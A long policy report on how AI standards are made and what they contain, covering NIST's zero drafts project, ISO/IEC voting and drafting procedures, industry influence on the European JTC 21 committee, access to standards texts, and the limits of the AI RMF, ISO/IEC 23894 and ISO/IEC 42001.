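NIST acknowledged in the 2024 plan that the field would benefit from a more rigorous way to judge readiness, and wrote that work on this was under way, including at NIST. Published proposals for AI seem scarce. Lane's report deals with measuring a standard's effects, which is a separate problem. NASA's technology readiness levels are a rough model. They run from one, for basic principles, to nine, for a system that has worked on real missions. A similar scale might help, but a standard also depends on experts agreeing, and they may not yet agree on a technique that works well.

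A rigorous test would have to grade narrow proposals, such as a protocol for red-teaming medical chatbots, rather than whole topics, and specify in advance what evidence counts. For a test method, the evidence should show that separate laboratories get similar results when they apply the draft to the same system, and that those results predict something about how the system behaves in use. For documentation, several teams could fill in the same template for the same model, and researchers could check whether readers draw the same conclusions from each version.

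The graders would need a date for reassessment and a rule for combining the criteria so that strong demand couldn't make up for weak science. Someone should also review past judgments. If the sub-topics that NIST called ready in 2024 haven't produced usable standards after several years, either the test was too generous or the committees were too slow, and the review should try to establish which. These steps aren't unusual, but comparisons between laboratories cost money and take time, and the people who want standards want them soon.

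### Too early or too late

NIST argues for waiting because a premature standard could hold back innovation and "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, agreed in its May 2024 comments on the draft plan. It wanted standards bodies not to get ahead of the science, to leave room for innovation, but in the same letter it called the timely creation of standards "essential". Those positions are consistent only if committees stick to topics where the science is already good enough.

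The case for acting now is that some decisions can't wait. *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) reports that people involved in AI standards have repeatedly told NIST they need some of them "ASAP". Legislators may have already passed a law that relies on unfinished standards, as happened in the European Union. A hospital that wants a diagnostic tool this year has to compare the products on sale this year, and an insurer has to question applicants before covering their AI errors. Without a standard, hospitals and insurers will use whatever questionnaire or benchmark is available, which could easily be worse than a committee's imperfect standard. NIST has also heard that delay could leave companies with a patchwork of governance frameworks.

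People who want to delay a standard need to show that adopting it early would do damage that a later revision couldn't easily undo, for example because contracts and regulations had come to depend on a weak test. Incomplete science isn't enough of a reason, since the science is incomplete for nearly everything in AI. They should also be able to name the research result that would end the wait. Otherwise the delay could continue indefinitely, which would benefit any company that doesn't want a standard.

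Advocates of early standards have to show that a provisional standard would lead to better decisions. If two auditors would reach different verdicts with it, or if systems that pass are no safer than systems that fail, hospitals and insurers would feel reassured without learning whether a system is safe. They may then take risks they would have avoided if they had known how little anyone could tell them. Advocates also need a plan for correcting the standard once people rely on it.

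Whether to standardise early probably depends on the kind of standard. A poor vocabulary or documentation format is a nuisance, but a committee can amend it fairly easily. A pass mark for dangerous behaviour could help a harmful system reach the public if it measures the wrong thing. The case for standardising early is therefore strongest for terms and documentation and weakest for safety tests, which governments may want most.

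### The zero drafts project

NIST launched the zero drafts project in March 2025 as a pilot to speed up the development of AI standards and involve more people in writing them. It accepts that these aims are hard to achieve together. It plans to do much of the early work in public, before a formal committee takes over. NIST proposes topics and asks which matter most, publishes an outline for each one it selects, turns the outline into a draft, revises the draft after more comments and submits the result to a standards body. People can contribute without joining a committee, by emailing comments or speaking at listening sessions hosted by outside organisations.

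NIST proposed four topics, all related to the top tier of its ranking. Based on public input, it went ahead with documentation and with testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and it adjusted the topics to limit overlap with existing standards projects. It set aside a map of concepts for the parts of AI systems and the people who build them, and a standard on technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, but may return to both if it extends the pilot.

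NIST narrowed both of the chosen topics once it began drafting, which exposed gaps that their readiness tiers had not shown. In 2024, NIST had ranked transparency about "system and data characteristics" as ready. Its *Extended Outline* (2025), published in September, proposed covering only datasets and models, because researchers had studied the documentation of whole systems less thoroughly. For testing, NIST chose a general framework and ruled out detailed recommendations on particular methods, because the methods were changing too fast.

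The decision to leave out systems matters for safety because the public uses not just a chatbot's model but also the software around it, such as filters that block dangerous answers. In the project's first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) define a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes such filters. They say they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others, and they invite suggestions.

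The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had pressed NIST for clearer guidance on system-level documentation when it commented on the outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group has a good point, because a description of the model alone can mislead people about the product they use. But committees can't base a standard on good practice that barely exists, and NIST was at least following its own rule that standards should not get ahead of the science.

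### What the documentation templates contain

The July 2026 draft has a dataset template with seven fields and a model template with eight. Each field has a base status and a second status in what the draft calls a default profile. A profile is an add-on that adapts a template to particular circumstances. Anyone can write one, and it can make a field's status stricter but not looser. A profile for medical data, for example, would probably make a privacy policy compulsory.

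| Field | Dataset: base | Dataset: default profile | Model: base | Model: default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Sometimes required |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | No such field | No such field |
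| Design | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | No such field | No such field | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Sometimes required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Sometimes recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The base templates require only the identifying field. A developer could give enough detail to distinguish its model from others, publish no test results, and still claim conformity. If the developer does include test results in the document, it has to put them in the evaluation field. Readers of a conforming document therefore know where to look for information, but can't assume that the developer has provided it.

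The default profiles are more demanding, but unevenly. If people have publicly traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, the dataset profile requires an analysis of the dataset's risks. The model profile only recommends a risk analysis in the same situation, and it's hard to see why the rule for models should be weaker. Even the default model profile makes information about outside evaluation optional. An organisation that certifies documents could require the risk analysis for models, since Amironesei and Dunietz allow a certification scheme to treat recommended fields as required.

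In the 2025 outline, NIST proposed that organisations "should" provide every field, which in ISO's vocabulary is a recommendation. The 2026 draft has firmer rules about form but lower expectations about content. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that the base templates need to be flexible because they have to work in every context. Industry groups had asked for something similar. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, wanted a tiered approach and protection for proprietary information, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wanted a practical and scalable framework. It isn't clear whether their comments prompted the change.

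Much of the remaining text is advice on producing good documents. Organisations should start well before a model is nearly finished, share the work among several people and keep the published version up to date. The text also discusses conflicts between these goals. Details about training data can help a customer judge a model but expose the people whose data it contains, and test results can help attackers as well as customers. Each organisation has to decide how to weigh these risks and benefits, and the text advises leaving out private and proprietary information. That's realistic for a voluntary standard, but it also lets a company justify withholding an embarrassing result.

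The templates would still give a starting point to organisations that lack the resources to design their own, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) points out. They would also make models easier to compare if developers fill in the optional fields. NIST has invited organisations to try the templates and report what they learn, which may provide some of the practical evidence that the 2024 ranking lacked.

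### Where the testing draft stands

The testing document is further behind. NIST (2025) announced the outline in the summer of 2025 and took comments until 12 September. When NIST updated the project's page on 30 July 2026, it had still published only the outline.

Most of that outline is about concepts. NIST treats evaluation as the general term. Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Testing is a form of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. For example, a supplier may verify that a translation tool does everything in the contract, but the customer may still find during validation that it garbles the legal documents it was bought to translate. People who confuse these terms can easily mistake one kind of evidence for another.

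NIST also plans guidance on how an organisation should set its objectives, choose methods within its budget and keep its assessors independent. One example is a company that wants to know whether a system is secure but examines only the model and misses the infrastructure around it. An appendix would list current methods with their strengths and weaknesses, though NIST concedes the list will be incomplete. NIST also expects that evaluation may never fully settle some disputed questions about ethical behaviour. A framework like this could help a company plan its tests, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

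### Seventeen months to a first draft

The documentation draft appeared nearly 17 months after the project began, and more than nine months after comments on its outline closed on 17 October 2025. Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026, and NIST still had to revise the text before submitting it. This is not obviously fast for a project meant to accelerate standards, on one of the better-studied topics in AI.

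The fair comparison, though, is with the time a committee would have needed to write an equally complete text, and nobody knows that yet. The draft already follows ISO's conventions and critics have had two rounds to object, which could save a committee many months. But members who took no part in NIST's consultation might reopen the same arguments. A text with so few requirements may also pass more easily than most, so quick approval wouldn't show that the method works for a contentious topic such as red-teaming.

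The finished draft will go to INCITS/AI, the American committee. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a new project and SC 42 accepts, the formal stages of drafting and voting begin. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the text after that. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST will contribute heavily but be "just one voice among many", and either committee could turn the draft down.

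## How a consensus standard is drafted, how long it takes and who takes part

If SC 42 takes up NIST's documentation draft, the text will go through the same stages as any other international AI standard. The rules for those stages changed recently. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced in its mid-year newsletter that a single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives would replace a main text and three supplements from 5 October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, is a useful example of the process because its main dates are public. It was written under earlier rules, so the current ballot lengths given below may differ from the ones its drafters faced.

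### From proposal to publication

Only national bodies vote on an international standard, and each country has one vote. National bodies that commit to a committee's work are called participating members, or P-members. The table is based on the current Directives from ISO/IEC (2026).

| Stage | Text | Who decides | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Outline or early study | The committee | No ballot; the item lapses after 24 months |
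| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group | No ballot |
| Committee (the chair can skip it) | Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether P-members agree | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard | All national bodies | 12 weeks |
| Approval (unnecessary if the enquiry leads to no technical changes) | Final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks |
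| Publication | International Standard | No vote | Up to 6 weeks to publish |

A proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members that vote, and a country that votes against has to give a reason or its vote doesn't count. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those voting in favour must also nominate experts to work on the standard. A proposal on a narrow safety technique could therefore win the vote easily and still fail because only three countries have experts in it, although the committee can ask for an exemption in that situation.

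The experts then write the working draft. National bodies appoint them, but most act in a personal capacity. This early work took most of the time spent on ISO/IEC 42001. According to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the project began in August 2020 and reached its public draft in November 2022.

National bodies send most of their technical comments at the committee stage. The committee has to respond to every comment but can reject it, and the secretariat records what the committee did about each one. The public can usually comment at the enquiry stage. In Britain, anyone with a free account with the national standards body could read the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and comment on it until 2 January 2023.

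At this point, the rules forbid a yes vote that depends on changes. A country that likes most of a draft but objects to one clause must either vote no and give technical reasons, or vote yes without knowing whether the clause will change. If the final draft then goes to a ballot, nobody can make technical changes to it, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review.

That review has a deadline, called the "stability date", which for a first edition is no more than five years away. Before then, the committee must confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. Each confirmation can last up to 12 years. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) criticises the five-year cycle as far too slow for AI. A committee can start a revision at any time, so the criticism is a little unfair, but starting early only helps if the revision is quick. SC 42's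 generative AI amendment to its terminology standard was under way by 2024, and ISO's catalogue lists it as past its enquiry vote but still unpublished.

### Consensus without unanimity

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus also requires an effort to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Under the Directives, the committee's leadership alone decides, case by case, what counts as an important part of the interests concerned.

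Suppose a consumer group argues throughout drafting that a clause on acceptable risk is too weak. The chair can conclude that the group is not an important enough part of the interests concerned, record its objection in the minutes and proceed. If the chair decides that the opposition is sustained, the leadership has to try in good faith to resolve it, but doesn't have to succeed. The group can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle it.

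The formal ballots are more mechanical. An enquiry draft passes if at least two thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The count excludes abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments.

A draft fails if 24 P-members vote, 17 for and seven against, and nobody else votes. The 17 votes in favor are 70.8% of the total, above the required two thirds, but the seven against are 29.2%, above the limit of a quarter. If one of the seven switched to yes, the draft would pass with exactly 25% against. If that member abstained instead, the draft would still fail, because six of the 23 votes (26.1%) would be against.

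When only P-members vote, the quarter rule is the stricter one. The two-thirds rule matters when other countries also vote. If the P-members split 15 to 9 in favour and 16 other national bodies all vote yes, only 22.5% of all votes are against, but the draft fails because only 62.5% of the P-members support it. Countries that took no part in the work can therefore help block a draft, but they can't get it approved if more than a third of the P-members vote against it.

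A fairly small group can stop a standard under these rules. NIST lists helping to form coalitions that "push back on ill-founded work" among the ways Americans can get involved in AI standards. Such coalitions are useful when a draft goes beyond what the science supports, but countries whose industries would rather avoid a strict standard can use them too.

### Forty months for one standard

iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a catalogue entry from a standards retailer, gives 26 August 2023 as the due date for ISO/IEC 42001, exactly three years after the project started. SC 42 missed it by almost four months. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* has dates for the later stages of the standard on AI risk management, and Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 42007* has them for the start of a project on certification schemes.

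| Document | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (management systems), whole project | Start, 26 August 2020 | Publication, 18 December 2023 | 40 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, later stages | Public draft, 9 November 2022 | Publication, 18 December 2023 | 13 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (risk management), later stages | Public draft, 21 January 2022 | Publication, 1 February 2023 | 12 |
| ISO/IEC 42007 (certification schemes), first stage | Proposal ballot opens, 2 July 2024 | Registration as a project, 14 November 2024 | 4 |

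The two published standards took about a year to go from a complete public draft to publication, though these are only a few cases. A better starting text, such as one of NIST's zero drafts, can shorten the earlier stages but would do much less to shorten that last year.

The procedure explains a good part of the delay. Under the current rules, the standard voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, and the secretariat and the central offices have up to another 50 weeks in total to prepare, circulate and publish the agreed texts. A project that used all of this time would spend about 20 months on procedure, not counting drafting. But a committee that shortened the proposal ballot, skipped the committee stage and needed no technical changes after the enquiry would have only 20 weeks of ballots.

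ISO and IEC push committees to finish. Their central offices automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, or the enquiry stage six months before that limit. An international standard can get one extension of up to a year. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results from a draft method doesn't count toward the limit, so a well-tested standard can take longer than 36 months even without an extension.

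AI changed a lot while SC 42 was writing ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a text generator used mainly by developers, a couple of months before the project started. The public draft came out three weeks before ChatGPT, and GPT-4 was released before the final standard was published. A management standard can remain largely usable through such changes, because a company can review its risks regularly whatever kind of model it uses. A test method is more likely to become outdated. SC 42's existing specification for measuring performance covers systems that sort items into categories. Its planned replacement adds three other predictive tasks, such as recommending products, but not text generation. ISO's catalogue lists separate projects on red-teaming and on the quality of text-generating systems as newly registered.

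The delay is worse when one standard depends on another. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006*, the draft cleared its enquiry stage in October 2024, ten months after ISO/IEC 42001 went on sale. SC 42 has since published ISO/IEC 42006.

### Faster documents and what they give up

A committee in a hurry can publish something less than a full international standard.

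| Type | Vote needed to publish | Can it set requirements? | Maximum life |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two thirds of P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes | None |
| Technical Specification | Two thirds of P-members | Yes | None |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of P-members | Yes | Six years |
| Technical Report | Simple majority of P-members | No | None |

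The last three types need only one eight-week ballot on the text, and countries outside the committee don't vote in it. The draft that failed by 17 votes to 7 would pass as any of them. The Directives list conversion to a technical specification as an option when an enquiry draft fails. Participants in an open workshop can write an international workshop agreement without going through a committee. It also expires after six years at most unless a committee converts it into another type of document.

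Faster routes to publication require less agreement. A publicly available specification can go ahead with 13 countries in favour and 11 against. Committees can also publish competing specifications on the same subject, so a company may be able to choose the one that suits it. These looser rules are reasonable while the science is unsettled, provided that customers and regulators notice which kind of document they are reading. Several of SC 42's projects closest to safety are technical specifications, including those on red-teaming, the risks of generative AI and the resilience of AI systems.

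*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that standards bodies must work faster, or companies will set the rules by default through their own platforms. It cites the early internet, where open protocols that engineers kept revising beat a more rigid set from the formal standards system. It also warns that fast standards need credibility, which comes from transparency, repeated validation and visible adoption. The internet comparison is weaker for safety standards, because rapid revision only works if people discover the flaws, and a poor risk assessment method can stay in use for years without anyone noticing.

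Speed also conflicts with broad participation. In September 2025 the secretary of JTC 21, the European AI committee, told national governments in slides that the committee had missed its deadlines partly because the subject is technically difficult, consensus takes time and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC responded by shortening administrative steps and adding resources, and later that year they allowed some AI standards to skip the final vote.

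### Who takes part

The best public evidence on membership is about JTC 21, which campaigners have examined closely because its standards support a law. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the committee at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). CEN has members in 34 countries, so roughly a third had nobody registered.

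CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the experts involved in JTC 21 or their employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one from LinkedIn and other public sources for *Bias baked in* (2025). It found 143 people who said they were involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
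| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each, while most European companies had one. Euronews (2025) reported the findings with the same figure of 55% for companies and consultancies combined.

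A March 2025 survey of the experts by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness seems to contradict this count. According to the European Commission, the survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Neither count is very strong evidence. The campaigners found fewer than half of the committee's members, and people whose employers value the publicity may be more likely to mention standards work on LinkedIn. The survey results are on a platform that outsiders can't access, and the Commission has no official statistics of its own.

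The two counts may be compatible. A self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" in a survey, while Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultancies as business because they don't have to disclose which clients are paying them. If the 24 consultants in its sample counted as independents, and the 29 others weren't from industry, the business share would fall from 55% to 38%. The dispute is largely about whom consultants represent, so requiring them to disclose their clients would do more to settle it than another survey.

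Other research suggests that most participants come from industry. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the vast majority of those involved are AI industry representatives with technical backgrounds. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes most participation to large multinationals that can maintain teams of experts. It adds that weaker European groups may have even less influence when JTC 21 adopts a text from ISO and IEC, because more countries took part in writing it. In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of JTC 21 and defended this as a feature of highly technical standards.

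American policy calls for countering "authoritarian influence" in standards bodies, but the evidence about China is thinner than this policy suggests. In the sample of 143, four people represented a Chinese company, all of them from Huawei, and two others had recently left it. The sample is weak evidence about SC 42, where China is a full member and has led a working group. China has one vote in SC 42 ballots, the same as Ireland. Any larger influence would have to come from proposing projects, supplying experts and editing drafts, and a head count does not measure how well anyone does those things.

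### What it costs to have a say

ISO and IEC forbid meeting hosts from charging participants a fee and ask them to offer remote access where possible. The bigger costs are staff time, travel and, in many countries, membership of the national standards body. A project may need someone who can read successive drafts, write technical comments and attend meetings for three years. A charity with six employees usually can't spare someone for this work, whereas Microsoft can make it part of an employee's job. Experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) described barriers such as the time commitment as prohibitive for civil society.

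Large companies have a further advantage in Europe, because a firm with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body and get an expert appointed through each. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumers' organisation BEUC, also saw experts from different countries defend comments from their own company. ISO and IEC committees can limit how many experts each country sends to a working group, but that doesn't limit how many work for the same company.

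Civil society and small firms do take part. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standards work, and all four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the AI Act. Children's rights and equality groups also participate.

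ETUC receives about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and ANEC, the consumer body, receives about €1.37 million. This modest funding has to cover other subjects besides AI. The environmental body mostly observes the process. The Commission concedes that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with the skills it requires.

### Whether membership changes the text

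Skewed membership matters most if it produces weaker standards, which it plausibly could. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, says drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the starting point for everyone else, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the cheaper it is for the company to comply. ISO and IEC reinforce this advantage by asking whoever proposes a project to supply a first draft if possible.

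Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, similarly said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

None of this evidence links a particular clause to a particular group of companies. Corporate Europe Observatory relies on interviews, some of them anonymous, and on the head count. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were. Companies pushing for vague text could have caused those problems, but so could a committee full of first-time drafters working on a new subject.

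One outcome went against the preference Hallensleben described. ISO/IEC 42001 was the obvious international text to use for the AI Act's rules on quality management, but the Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. JTC 21 wrote a separate European standard instead. This is stronger evidence for the value of an outside check than for the committee's balance, because the Commission was the one that rejected the international text.

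It is therefore reasonable to infer that industry influences the text, but nobody has demonstrated it. To test this properly, researchers would need to compare successive drafts, identify who proposed each important change and check whether proposals from large companies succeeded more often than others of similar quality. They could do much of this with the comment records that committees already keep, but they would also need to know who employs the experts. The European rules keep both the records and the affiliations private.

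### Access to drafts and finished standards

CEN and CENELEC bar participants from sharing working documents outside the bodies involved. When participants use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes, the code of conduct also bars them from revealing another participant's identity or affiliation without that person's consent. Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a general ban on revealing anyone's identity or affiliation, but the full wording, which the Commission quotes, covers only that situation. Many committees have a similar rule so that people can speak frankly. The effect may be wider in practice than the text, since one participant from a nonprofit understood the rules to forbid even discussing who was on the committee.

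The price of the published standard is a separate barrier. ISO (2023) sells the 51-page ISO/IEC 42001 for 225 Swiss francs. That is a small expense for a company seeking certification, but an obstacle for a journalist or job applicant who wants to know what a certificate on a firm's website means. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for organising the work and checking its quality. If they gave the texts away, governments or members would have to cover those costs, and higher membership fees could keep out the small organisations that already struggle to attend.

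US courts have allowed people to post copyrighted standards online mostly when those standards have become part of the law. In *Veeck* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that copyright did not stop a man from posting the building codes of two Texas towns, because the towns had enacted them as law. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), another appeals court ruled that a nonprofit could post standards that federal agencies had incorporated into regulations. The court treated the free, noncommercial copies as fair use, so the standards bodies kept their copyright. Most AI standards in the United States are voluntary, and neither ruling gives the public free access to those.

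The EU's Court of Justice has gone further. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that harmonised standards are part of EU law even though private organisations write them, and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail. In March 2024, in a case that the same American nonprofit, Public.Resource.Org, had brought against the Commission, the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards the nonprofit had requested.

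The Commission reads that ruling narrowly. In its view, a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal lists it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay private. The Journal had not listed any standard for the AI Act when the Commission took this position. In October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced that it had listed EN 18286, the quality-management standard. If so, by the Commission's reasoning, the public should be able to get that text on request.

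### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She found this hard to reconcile with the court rulings. She asked the Commission 13 questions and requested documents that included the names and affiliations of JTC 21's members.

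The Commission replied that the statement had been quoted incompletely, and accepted that it has to monitor the process and assess the finished standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could advise on the law and comment on drafts, but the standards bodies decided the technical content. The Commission said it could not supply the experts' affiliations because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

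That gap is surprising because the Commission's request for AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation. Such reports seem hard to check without knowing whom the experts work for.

The campaigners wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, which cover balance, conflicts of interest and transparency. The Commission objected that the conflict-of-interest rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. This is a good argument against that rule but a much weaker one against publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. That business is selling standards, and buyers would still need the text of a standard if its drafters' employers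 were made public.

CEN and CENELEC replied that they had done more to inform the public about AI than about other subjects. They pointed to a public website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They also cited the public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment on a finished draft. The enquiry is the most valuable of these because it gives outsiders the text while they can still change it. But by then the experts have usually settled the structure and the main compromises, and an outsider who objects to a weak clause cannot find out who asked for it.

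## What risk-management standards require and where they fall short

The three main documents on managing AI risk are ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). All three describe how a company should identify, assess and respond to risks, but none sets a level of safety that a product has to reach.

Suppose a company pays for access to a general-purpose AI model and builds a medical advice service on it. People type in their symptoms, and the service tells them whether they need a doctor and how urgently. Its most dangerous mistake would be to tell someone having a heart attack to rest at home.

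### The four functions of the AI RMF

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing something the organisation should have in place.

Govern covers the whole company. The medical advice company would write a policy on AI risk, keep an inventory of its AI systems, train its staff and record who is responsible for what. Executives would be answerable for decisions about release. The company would also plan for a failure at its model supplier and for shutting the service down safely.

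Map covers the particular service. The company writes down what the service is for, who will use it, the limits of the model's knowledge and the possible consequences of its errors. It estimates how likely each effect on people is and how large it would be, using incident reports and feedback from outsiders. It should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

Under the framework's measure function, the company chooses its tests, starting with the most serious risks, and tries the service in conditions close to real use. People who didn't build the service should take part in regular assessments. If the company can't measure a risk, such as the chance that regular users gradually stop seeing doctors, it records that it can't. A company can therefore follow the framework while knowing very little about one of its larger risks.

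In the Manage function, the company decides whether to launch. It ranks the risks and chooses whether to reduce, transfer (through insurance, for instance), avoid or accept each important one. After launch, it monitors the service and the underlying model, tells affected people about incidents and keeps a way to switch the service off.

Companies can pick whichever of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories suit them and apply its functions in almost any order. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", so a company that claims to follow the framework may have adopted all the subcategories or only a few.

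One subcategory of NIST's framework calls for a system to be "demonstrated to be safe", with remaining risk no greater than the risk tolerance. The company sets that tolerance unless a law or industry rule does. NIST also says development and deployment should stop when severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, but the company judges for itself whether it has reached that point.

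### The revision and the generative AI profile

The January 2023 text of NIST's AI RMF still appears to be the current one. A notice on NIST's online copy says a revision is in progress, but no text with the deletions that the 2025 AI Action Plan ordered seems to have appeared. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an anonymous online summary, found no second edition as of May 2026.

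The clearest candidate for deletion is a category under the govern function that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing it could change who takes part in risk decisions. It wouldn't change the four functions or the company's freedom to set its own risk tolerance, so the revision the White House asked for doesn't address the framework's main weakness. NIST also originally promised a broader review, with formal outside input, by 2028.

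The framework came out about two months after ChatGPT, and NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or use. The same summary lists the profile's twelve risks, which range from information about chemical and biological weapons to intellectual property violations. Several matter to the medical advice company, including "confabulation," which means confident false statements, and "human-AI configuration," which includes people's tendency to trust a system too much. The list also covers privacy, harmful bias and problems with components from other suppliers.

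The profile is more specific than the framework because it suggests actions for dealing with these risks, but NIST (2025) describes them as actions that fit an organisation's own goals and priorities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well the established methods of risk management fit the most capable models. It says that the profile requires monitoring after release and, in some conditions, independent outside assessment. "Recommends" would be more accurate, since the profile is voluntary.

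### ISO/IEC 23894 and the process it borrows

ISO 31000 is a general guide to managing risk for any organisation. The organisation first decides what it is assessing and sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, analyses how likely and serious they are, compares them with the criteria and treats those that are too high. Throughout, it consults people, keeps records and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps this process and adds advice about AI.

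The medical advice company might start with a rule that its service should miss no more than one emergency in 100. Next it would look for sources of risk. ISO/IEC 23894 lists several that are common in AI, including a complex environment, a lack of transparency and technology that isn't ready for the job. The company could work out what might go wrong from incident reports on similar systems, studies of how people use the service, and interviews with experts. It should consult affected communities and civil society groups as well as customers and regulators. When it lists its safeguards, it should consider how well they work and how they might fail.

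This is useful advice, but it is only advice. ISO/IEC 23894 contains recommendations, so an auditor has no requirements to check a company against.

ISO/IEC 23894 also adopts ISO 31000's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be good or bad. This definition suits managers better than patients. For a company whose AI detects heart attacks, a missed heart attack is a risk, but so is a late launch that lets a competitor win the market. ISO/IEC 23894 encourages the company to consider people outside the business, but the company decides how much their safety counts against its other objectives.

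### ISO/IEC 42001 and the controls a company can leave out

ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements. They are in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10, which follow the same plan as ISO's other management-system standards.

| Clause | What the medical advice company has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which parts of the business the system covers, what role the company plays (such as developer, provider or user of AI) and whose needs matter |
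| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set objectives and risk criteria, and define how it will assess risks, treat them and judge the service's effects on people and society |
| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and treatments, and repeat them at planned intervals or when something important changes |
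| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor the system, run internal audits and have top management review the results |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and keep improving the system |

The "performance" in the title of clause 9 is mainly that of the management system, and the company chooses what to monitor and measure. Reviewers could find that every meeting took place and every document was up to date without learning how many emergencies the service missed.

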